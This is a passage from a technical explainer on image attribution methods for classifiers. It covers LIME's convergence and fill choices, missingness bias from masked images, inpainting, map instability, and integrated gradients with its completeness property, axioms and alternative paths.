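For the second problem, they suggest checking how well the surrogate fits the sampled masks and showing the result to the user. The *lime package* measures this fit with R², the share of the weighted variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces, which is 1 for a perfect fit. In the toy example, R² is 0.68 with equal weights and 0.43 when k is 0.25, even though the surrogate is closer to the true score of the full photograph with the second setting. R² is lower there because the scores vary less among the heavily weighted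 masks. A low R² can indicate a poor fit, but R² isn't a good way to choose a kernel width. It also can't be used to detect the sepia problem. If the score barely changes when superpixels disappear, a surrogate with coefficients near zero may fit the samples closely and still leave out the reason for the prediction.

### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui argue that LIME should give sensible answers for models simple enough to analyse by hand before anyone trusts it on a deep network. They studied the default image version without its small ridge penalty.

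Garreau and Mardaoui first show that, for a classifier with bounded scores, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows. These values depend on the model, the image and LIME's settings, but not on which masks were drawn. LIME therefore has a definite quantity to estimate, but the result doesn't show that 1,000 masks are enough to estimate it well. The number of masks the theorem requires grows with d⁷ · exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. With 60 superpixels and the default width, that factor alone exceeds 10⁴⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. Experiments are needed to measure how much real maps vary from run to run.

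The limiting coefficients are also linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. This can settle the question about the fretboard. Subtracting the coefficients for "acoustic guitar" from those for "electric guitar" gives the explanation of the difference between the two probabilities. If the fretboard has the same coefficient for both, it drops out, leaving the features that favoured the electric guitar. The subtraction works directly with the software's default fit, which keeps every superpixel for every class, but not with the paper's version, in which the lasso may choose different superpixels for the two classes.

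**Shape detectors.** The simplest non-linear model that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the image contains the shape and the fill is black. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, exactly as one would hope. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about

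1 / 2^(p−1),

and the rest get about 0. Experiments on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks and five repetitions, matched the predictions.

Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly among the relevant superpixels. The shares are equal, but their total shrinks as the number of superpixels grows. Two superpixels get 1/2 each, for a total of 1. Three get 1/4 each, for a total of 0.75, and five get 1/16 each, for about 0.31. With ten, each coefficient is about 0.002, because a random mask leaves all ten visible only once in 1,024 draws. Among 1,000 masks, the detector will therefore respond to the original photograph and perhaps one other image. A classifier that needed all of a large object to be visible would be very hard for LIME to explain if the segmentation split that object into many superpixels. Real networks usually need less of the object to be visible, as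 the zebra that kept its label without a head suggests.

The split also doesn't depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains. If a boundary cuts off a single pixel of the shape, the superpixel containing that pixel gets as much credit as the superpixel containing the rest.

**Linear models.** Suppose instead that the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weight λ_u for pixel u. The coefficient of a superpixel is then

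Σ λ_u · (value of pixel u − fill at pixel u),

summed over its pixels, whatever the kernel width. With a black fill, whose value is zero, this is the region's contribution to the sum, so LIME gives the obvious answer.

LIME's default fill, the superpixel's mean colour, can hide a region's importance. The differences between the pixels and their mean add up to zero, so if a linear model gives every pixel in the superpixel the same weight, the coefficient is exactly 0, even if the region's brightness determines the prediction. Garreau and Mardaoui note that, for general models too, an important region can get a coefficient near zero if its fill looks like the original. Smooth sky, a white wall and fresh snow are likely cases, since replacing them with their mean colour hardly changes them. This would not affect the husky and wolf experiment that made LIME well known, in which a classifier relied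 on snow, because Ribeiro and colleagues used grey as the fill.

### A connection to integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui used the result for linear models to approximate LIME without random masks. If a linear function approximates the network well enough between the photograph and its fill, the formula above approximates LIME's coefficients. For the linear function, they used the network's average gradient along a straight line of images from the photograph to a copy in which every superpixel has its mean colour. The gradient at the photograph alone would be a poor choice because the network's output may be saturated there. Multiplying the average gradient by the difference between the two images, pixel by pixel, gives integrated gradients with the mean-colour copy as the baseline. Adding up the results within each superpixel approximates its LIME coefficient.

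They compared the two on 1,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 larger photographs from an ImageNet competition. For each image, they took the five superpixels with the largest positive values under each method and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and randomly chosen lists would score about 0.05.

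| Images | Network | Agreement on the top five |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 hidden layer | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 0.71 |
| ImageNet competition | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet competition | DenseNet121 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet competition | InceptionV3 | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five, far more than expected by chance. Where the lists differ, the chosen regions often lie close together. However, the near-perfect agreement comes from a network that classified only 35% of its images correctly, and the match is weakest for the large networks that people most want to explain. The coefficients also differ considerably, even when the top regions are the same.

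The shortcut needs only 20 gradient computations, while LIME needs 1,000 runs of the network. Garreau and Mardaoui did not test whether its explanations are good. Agreement with LIME can't show that they are, because both methods used the same mean-colour image to represent absence and so would tend to overlook the same smooth regions.

The connection also requires a model whose output changes smoothly with the pixels. A random forest's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients would give every superpixel 0. LIME can still find large coefficients, because hiding a superpixel can make the score jump. Kernel SHAP, a later method based on Shapley values, has the same advantage because it also fits a linear surrogate to masked inputs. It differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the masked inputs.

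## Do masked images test the model or the mask?

Covering part of a photograph removes evidence but also adds a fill, so the change in the class score has two sources:

f(x) − f(masked x) = effect of the lost evidence + effect of the fill.

Occlusion and LIME measure only the total. When the masked image is out of distribution, the second term can be large and either positive or negative.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe a network that gave an aerial photograph a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land". A black rectangle over part of the farmland raised the probability to 0.99. Occlusion would give that patch an attribution of −0.09, as if the hidden farmland had been evidence against farmland. Plenty of farmland remained visible, which explains why the probability didn't fall, but not why it rose. With most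 of the image black, the probability was still 0.38. This kind of response also affects LIME, because if the probability barely changes until most of the scene is black, the superpixels get nearly equal coefficients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns of a similar problem with microscope slides, where a solid-colour patch distorts the attributions because it doesn't look like tissue.

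### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the extent of such reactions and called the distortion missingness bias. Their main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed more and more patches, in random order or in order of salience, and recorded how the predicted labels changed. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they removed patches by painting them black.

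When half of the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The labels make some sense, since a photograph with scattered black squares looks a little like a crossword.

ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so Jain and colleagues mostly blame the black squares rather than the loss of evidence. They measured salience with a gradient map, which can miss saturated evidence, so some of the "unimportant" patches may have mattered. But lost evidence would not explain why the model predicted mazes. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database of related words. The pattern held for other convolutional networks, other solid colours and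 superpixels, though it was weaker for very large patches.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) found the same thing in the images that LIME produces. The study ran LIME with a grey fill on 200 photographs, using 500 masks for each. The classifier gave about one in five of the 100,000 masked images one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). In a photograph of a freight car, a grey patch over part of the car lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003.

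The three-region classifier shows how this can change a map. Suppose that it works as before with at most one region hidden, but classifies an image with two or more grey regions as a jigsaw puzzle, so that the cat score drops to 0. With equal weights on the eight masks, LIME's value for each eye rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and its value for the background rises from 0.2 to 0.65. The background now ranks above the eyes, although the evidence in the photograph is the same. Occlusion hides one region at a time here, so its attributions don't change. LIME is more vulnerable because nearly all of its masks hide about half of the image.

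### Leaving patches out altogether

A vision transformer lets us hide a region of an image without filling it in. It cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues simply deleted the tokens of the patches they wanted to hide. A convolutional network can't do this, because its filters slide over a complete grid of pixels.

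ViT-S, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes when half of the image patches were removed. It usually kept its original label, and when the label changed, the new one tended to be related. For a photograph of a flatworm with different sets of patches missing, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) has more examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong and transformers get right.

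Jain and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions depend on the people in a picture, which someone debugging it might want to know. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs of everyday scenes. ResNet-50's predictions about the other objects changed more than the transformer's did, so a developer using black patches would probably overestimate how much ResNet-50 relies on people.

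Deleting the tokens accounted for only part of the improvement. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out, though more than when their tokens were deleted. Token deletion requires a transformer and access to its internals, so it doesn't work on a web service that accepts only images. Because superpixels rarely follow the edges of the patches, Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a removed superpixel touched, which hides somewhat more than the mask specifies.

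Another option is to train the model on masked images. After Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out, black squares affected its predictions much less. But this training produces a new network, and an explanation of the new network may not hold for the one already in use.

### What the fill does to LIME's maps

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with 1,000 masks and eight fill colours, one for each combination of full or zero red, green and blue. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches under two different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would, on average over all 28 pairs of colours and 10,000 photographs. The colour would matter little if LIME mainly measured the evidence in the photograph. ViT-S with deleted tokens has no fill, so its maps agree automatically, and this agreement doesn't show that they are right.

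They also tested whether LIME's top-ranked patches mattered by removing them and counting how often the predicted label changed. ResNet-50's own LIME map did no better than a random ranking or a map made for a different network, but for ViT-S, removing the patches ranked highest by its own map changed the labels fastest.

ResNet-50's LIME maps may have had some value despite this result, because the test itself paints patches black, and black patches change ResNet-50's predictions almost wherever they fall. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test on the ResNet-50 they had trained with masked images, its own map clearly beat the others. So the fill can spoil both a map and the test of that map, and it also affects comparisons of accuracy between methods.

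### Measuring and correcting the bias

One way to put a number on missingness bias is to compare how often a classifier predicts each class with and without masks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

bias = Σ q(c) · ln(q(c) / p(c)).

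Here p(c) is the share of untouched images that get label c, and q(c) is the share of masked images that do. The bias is 0 if the shares match. If a classifier labels half of the untouched brain scans "healthy" but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4, or about 0.19. In one of Sridhar and colleagues' examples, a transformer labels a scan "tumour" but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover other parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible.

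Their correction, called MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b. It fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected predictions on masked images match the network's predictions on the same images without masks. This takes little compute, and the optimization problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution. Fitting a separate correction for each share of hidden patches works better than using one for all shares.

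On one of three sets of medical images, MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009, while a mean-colour fill only reduced it to 0.10. A transformer modified to ignore the hidden patches, as in Jain and colleagues' work, still had a bias of 0.15, so leaving patches out doesn't always solve the problem. Retraining the whole network did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007.

A low bias on this measure doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because some change in the class shares is legitimate. If a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable label for what remains, but MCal is still trained to predict "tumour". The maps also explain the corrected classifier, which differs slightly from the original. Still, in Sridhar and colleagues' test on brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, when shown alone, preserved the model's confidence better after the correction.

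A network can behave very differently on masked and unmasked images, so people can also build models that mislead mask-based explanations.

### Fills that look more natural

Most fixes try to make the masked image look more like a real one. Blur takes the least computation and avoids hard edges and foreign colours, but it may leave some of the evidence it was meant to remove. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs with four fills, and counted how many of the resulting images an Inception network still classified correctly.

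| What replaced the bird | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Across 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32 after the whole image was blurred. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced missingness bias without eliminating it. The fill with the lowest figure in the table is not necessarily the best. Noise may lower accuracy partly by disrupting the network, and some correct predictions with a generated background may be legitimate because the surroundings can provide clues to the species.

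A more principled approach is to average over everything that could plausibly have been in the gap. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the probability of class c with region r unseen as

p(c | rest) = E[p(c | rest, r)],

where the average runs over contents of r that fit the rest of the image. Zintgraf and colleagues' version of occlusion approximates this, but slowly. Chang and colleagues sampled the contents from an inpainter, a generative network that fills gaps in photographs. They also searched for one informative mask, much as Fong and Vedaldi did, instead of testing every patch, and this took about a minute per image.

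In a test on 1,971 photographs, a smaller share of the highlighted area fell outside the object with the paper's best inpainter than with mean colour, blur or noise. That is encouraging, but a map can concentrate on the object even if the network relies on the background. The paper's method also needed to replace fewer pixels to lower the class score. However, the same inpainter helped to make the maps and replaced the pixels in this test, which the paper acknowledges may have given it an advantage.

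Agarwal and Nguyen used the same inpainter, DeepFill, to fill masked regions in occlusion and LIME. Inpainting reduced false reactions to patches outside the object's bounding box. Masking a 53-pixel patch there changed the probability by 0.09 on average with grey and by 0.04 with inpainting. The error rate in locating objects fell modestly, from 41.9% to 39.0% for occlusion and from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME. DeepFill took 0.2 seconds to fill a 512-pixel image on a graphics processor, so 1,000 masks would add more than three minutes to each LIME map.

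### When the inpainter puts the evidence back

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used a newer inpainter, LaMa, and found that it could restore the object the mask was meant to hide. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but left traces of them around its edge, and LaMa used these traces to redraw the fruit. When Lindl and colleagues expanded the mask by 8 pixels, LaMa painted background instead, and the class probability fell sharply.

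Covering the edges solves only part of the problem, because what is missing can often be inferred from the rest of the picture. Suppose a classifier's score is the product of two values, one for each eye, which are 1 if the eye is present and 0 if it is absent. If a mask hides one eye, a good inpainter will probably paint another in its place. The score then stays at 1 and the hidden eye gets an attribution of 0, although the classifier needs both eyes. Chang and colleagues' formula has the same property, because it credits a region only for information that can't be inferred from its surroundings.

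An inpainter can also add evidence for a class. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed everything except the bird from photographs and used DeepFill to fill in the rest, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. They therefore recommend looking for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score, so that the inpainter only has to extend a background. Chang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest region that preserves the score, because searching for a region to remove produced more stray marks in their maps. Both groups used the same inpainter, so neither search is a safe default.

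Measures of realism can't settle which fill is best. Lindl and colleagues compared masked images with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures differences in the features that a classifier computes. LaMa scored 6.7, LIME's default mean-colour fill 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5, where lower is better. By this measure, DeepFill, the older inpainter, produced less natural images than flat patches of colour did. An inpainter that perfectly restored every hidden object would also score very well, even though it would hide nothing from the model being tested.

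Sometimes it isn't clear what an inpainted image tests. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) painted over the hairs in a photograph of a mole. The probability of the correct class fell from 55% to 34%, and "melanoma" became the most likely label. The network may have relied on the hairs or reacted to the repainted skin.

### Same photograph, different map

Even with a fixed fill, LIME can produce different maps of the same prediction because it draws its masks at random. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, show LIME maps of a burning match made with the same settings except for the random seed, the number that determines which masks the software draws.

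Agarwal and Nguyen measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five runs of 500 masks for each. They compared the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the regions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Fill | 50 superpixels | 150 superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Generated content | 0.67 | 0.38 |

With 150 superpixels, LIME estimates three times as many coefficients from the same number of masks, and with a grey fill the runs barely agree. Agarwal and Nguyen think the fill contributes to this disagreement because many grey images get a probability near zero whatever the mask hides, so the surrogate has little to fit. Of five such images made from a photograph of a white dog, four got the label "paper towel".

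Inpainting improved the agreement most on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while grey gave more consistent maps on some other pictures, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that this is because DeepFill fills in some kinds of image better than others, so inpainting doesn't reliably reduce instability.

The simplest remedy is to use more masks. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs of the network. Other remedies change how LIME samples. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) replaces LIME's independent random draws with samples from separate groups. SLICE, which *Beyond Pixels* (2024) reviews, discards spurious superpixels and adapts how it generates masked images.

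**Kernel width.** A narrow kernel increases random variation in the map. With 60 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, a mask that hides 22 of them has about 2.5 times the weight of one that hides 38. At a width of 0.1, it has about 300 times the weight. A few lightly masked images then dominate the fit, so the map depends heavily on which ones were sampled. The width also affects how much credit redundant evidence gets, so two studies with different widths may produce different maps even with unlimited masks.

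**Segmentation.** The choice of regions can matter as much as the number of masks. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, comparing the usual superpixels with regular grids and with boxes around the text. They measured the agreement between runs and how the class score changed as they removed the top-ranked regions from the page (deletion, lower is better) or added them to an empty page (insertion, higher is better).

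| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Quickshift, LIME's default, was the least repeatable. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of regions, since a 4 × 4 grid has only 16 coefficients to estimate and agreement fell as the grids became finer. The 4 × 4 grid gave the most consistent maps but one of the worst deletion scores, so repeatable maps aren't necessarily accurate. The text boxes did best on both other measures. They also showed that the classifier relied on identification codes printed on the documents, a known shortcut in this dataset that superpixels often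 obscured.

Photographs, which have no text boxes, raise the same problem. Hryniewska and colleagues point out that automatic superpixels can combine different objects or split up a zebra's stripes, and that a little noise in the image can change the superpixels' layout. Their tool lets the user outline regions by hand, while *Beyond Pixels* takes them from a model that segments images into meaningful parts. Both make the regions easier to interpret, but a region that covers a whole object can't show which part of the object mattered.

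Tests of stability may leave out variation in the superpixels. *GLIME* (2023), for example, uses ten random seeds for LIME's masks on each of 100 photographs but keeps the superpixels fixed to isolate the effect of the masks.

Occlusion uses no random sampling, but its maps also vary, depending on the patch size. When Agarwal and Nguyen used five sizes from 5 to 53 pixels, the average rank correlation between the maps was 0.40 with a grey fill and 0.32 with inpainting.

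Average scores over a dataset can hide these effects. In a study of seven attribution methods on 1,735 photographs, Bansal and colleagues found that individual maps could change a great deal with the settings while average accuracy hardly changed. Anyone explaining a single prediction should therefore repeat LIME with several seeds and settings. Changing only the seed won't reveal a bias from the fill, because that bias is the same in every run.

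## Why does integrated gradients add up gradients along a path?

Integrated gradients hides no regions and draws no random masks, so two runs with the same settings give the same map. It starts from the plain gradient and tries to fix its main fault, saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the fault with a model that has a single input number:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a model's score equals x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. When x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the score rises from 0 to 1. Only x changed, so x must account for the whole difference, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the score is flat there.

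The gradients between 0 and 2 supply the missing information. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the path's length, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1.

### From one number to a photograph

For an image, the same calculation gives every number i its own attribution:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

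The photograph is x and the baseline is x′. As α goes from 0 to 1, the image x′ + α(x − x′) changes in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. With a black baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues used for images, the photograph fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the difference between a pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the baseline. A pixel value that is the same in both images therefore gets an attribution of 0, regardless of how the model uses it.

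In the three-region classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.2·x3, all three presences equal α along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Until α reaches 0.5, the sum for the two eyes, x1 + x2, is below the cap of 1, and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.2). After that it is (0, 0, 0.2). The average over the path is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), and since each region moved by 1, these are also the attributions. The plain gradient and occlusion both gave (0, 0, 0.2).

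LIME with equal weights also gave (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), but the two methods don't always give the same values. If the score is the product of three presences, integrated gradients gives each region 1/3, while LIME gives each 1/4.

### Why the attributions add up

The three attributions sum to 1.2, which is the photograph's score minus the baseline's. This property is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(α) for the score of the image at point α on the path. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is

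g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i.

Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side one term at a time gives the sum of the attributions, so that sum must equal f(x) − f(x′).

When the baseline's score is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the class score. Sundararajan and colleagues used this property with a chemistry network and found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score, while all other pairs contributed −3%. Such percentages would mean little for a saliency map, because its values don't add up to a fixed total.

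The proof of completeness needs care because networks built from ReLUs have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the score is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the gradient gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for paths that don't run along a kink, provided that the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image.

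In the toy example, the path crosses the kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. But for the function max(x1, x2), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the line x1 = x2, where neither partial derivative exists. Integrated gradients is then undefined. Software that breaks the tie could return (1, 0), (0, 1) or something in between, all of which add up to 1. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring responses, could create such ties in a patch of uniform colour.

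### How many steps?

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m.

Integrated gradients blends the baseline and the photograph in m proportions, or steps, computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared smaller numbers of steps with 300 on AlexNet, an early image network, and chose 128.

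Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′), so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more steps if the total isn't close to that difference. The table shows the gap between the two for the toy classifier, with the gradient of the capped term set to zero at the kink.

| Where the gradients are taken | Each eye | Background | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each of 10 steps | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
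| End of each of 100 steps | 0.49 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.02 |
| Middle of each of 10 steps | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Middle of each of 11 steps | 0.45 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.09 |

With ten steps, the endpoints are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Only the first four fall before the kink at 0.5, so each eye gets 0.4. Using midpoints instead gives the exact answer, because five of the ten fall before the kink. This is partly luck, since with eleven steps the middle midpoint would land on the kink.

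The gap measures only the error in the sum of the attributions. Suppose f = x1² + 2·x2 − x2², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and 1. Ten endpoint steps give 1.1 and 0.9, and a single step gives 2 and 0. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 2, so the gap is zero even though the individual attributions are wrong.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed that such errors can be large in real networks. When ReLUs are a network's only non-linearity, the path divides into segments, and the gradient is constant within each one. The toy has two segments, one on each side of α = 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur located every segment and took one gradient in each to compute integrated gradients exactly. They compared these exact values with ordinary approximations, using the completeness check to choose the number of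 steps. On three networks for small CIFAR-10 images, the approximations had a mean relative error of 25% to 45%. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate with fewer samples.

A small gap is therefore a minimum requirement. A stricter test is to double the number of steps and check whether the map changes, though this takes more computation.

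Another approach is to design a network for which the number of steps is known in advance. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that process graphs. It replaces the ReLUs with polynomials, because Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule for choosing and weighting sample points, integrates polynomials exactly. A network with three of these polynomial blocks needs only four gradients. This doesn't help explain an existing image classifier, because replacing its ReLUs would change what it computes.

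### Six axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms, partly because they distrusted empirical tests. An axiom here is a property that any reasonable attribution method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one number and have different scores, that number gets a non-zero attribution | Nothing else could have caused the difference |
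| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | Credit should depend on what a network computes, not on how its weights are arranged |
| Dummy | A number that never affects the score gets 0 | It contributed nothing |
| Linearity | If a score is a weighted sum of two models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | The average of two networks should get the average of their maps |
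| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) | Each attribution then has a definite size and sign as part of the change in score |
| Symmetry | Two numbers that the model treats interchangeably get equal attributions if they match in the input and match in the baseline | Nothing distinguishes them |

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, as the one-number example showed. Occlusion isn't complete, since its attributions for the toy example add up to 0.2 instead of 1.2. Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms whenever its integral exists and the conditions for completeness hold. Its sensitivity follows from completeness because, when only one input number differs from the baseline, the others get 0 and that one gets the whole difference in output.

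Some well-known methods violate implementation invariance, including DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as another remedy for saturation. DeepLIFT replaces gradients with differences from a reference and passes them back through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues tested it on two small networks that both compute max(0, x1 − 1 − x2) for non-negative inputs. One subtracts the 1 from x1 − x2, and the other applies a ReLU to x1 − 1 before subtracting x2. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, since the chain rule yields the same gradient however the network arranges the calculation. DeepLIFT's results can differ because the chain rule doesn't hold for the larger differences it uses.

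Without this axiom, a map could reflect an accident of training, since different weights can produce the same function.

### Other ways from the baseline to the photograph

A straight line isn't the only path between two images. The left half of a photograph could fade in before the right half, for example. If γ(t) is the image at time t on some path from the baseline to the input, the corresponding attributions are

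A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂x_i · γ_i′(t) dt,

where γ_i′(t) is the speed at which number i is changing. Methods of this form are called path methods. The earlier argument for completeness works for them too, so every path gives the same total, but the shares can be very different.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with f = x1·x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On a graph with x1 along the horizontal axis, the attribution of x1 is the area of the unit square below the path, and the attribution of x2 is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so each variable gets 1/2. The curve x2 = x1² leaves 1/3 below and 2/3 above. If x1 rises all the way to 1 before x2 starts to increase, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. The variable that increases later gets a larger attribution because the other is already large by then.

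The meaning of the map therefore depends partly on the path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) notes that the path determines which regions of the model's behaviour enter the explanation. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) separates the choice of path from the choice of formula. Once the path is fixed, a short list of axioms forces the formula above, but the user or a generative model still has to choose the path.

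The case for the straight line comes from economics, where integrated gradients is known as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1974. In a cost-sharing problem, f is the cost of a project, each x_i is one participant's demand, and the baseline is no demand at all. Suppose the cost is (x1 + x2)² and the demands are 1 and 3, so the bill is 16. If participant 1 arrives first, they pay 1 and participant 2 pays 15. If participant 2 arrives first, they pay 9 and participant 1 pays 7. Aumann–Shapley pricing avoids choosing an order by letting both demands grow from zero in proportion. The average cost of an extra unit along the way is 4, so the participants pay 4 for one unit and 12 for three.

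### Is the straight line the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their axioms leave no alternative. Their argument had two steps, and later work found a gap in each.

The first step uses a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded from it that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, though they recognized that averages over several paths could also satisfy these axioms. One such average, based on Shapley values, gives different attributions from integrated gradients for min(x1, x2).

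Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn objected in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that Friedman's theorem is about costs, which never fall when somebody demands more. The theorem also applies only to rules that never assign a negative share. Neither condition suits a classifier, because its score can fall when a pixel gets brighter. If shares can be negative, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, and Friedman's theorem doesn't cover them.

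A path that doubles back can give an attribution the wrong sign. For f = x1·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 0.5), one such path raises x1 to 1, then raises x2 to 0.5, and finally lowers x1 to 0.5. The score stays at 0 in the first stage, rises by 0.5 in the second and falls by 0.25 in the third, so x1 gets −0.25 and x2 gets 0.5. These attributions add up correctly to 0.25, but x1's is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the score here. This could not happen on a path where each input moves in only one direction, or with an average over such paths.

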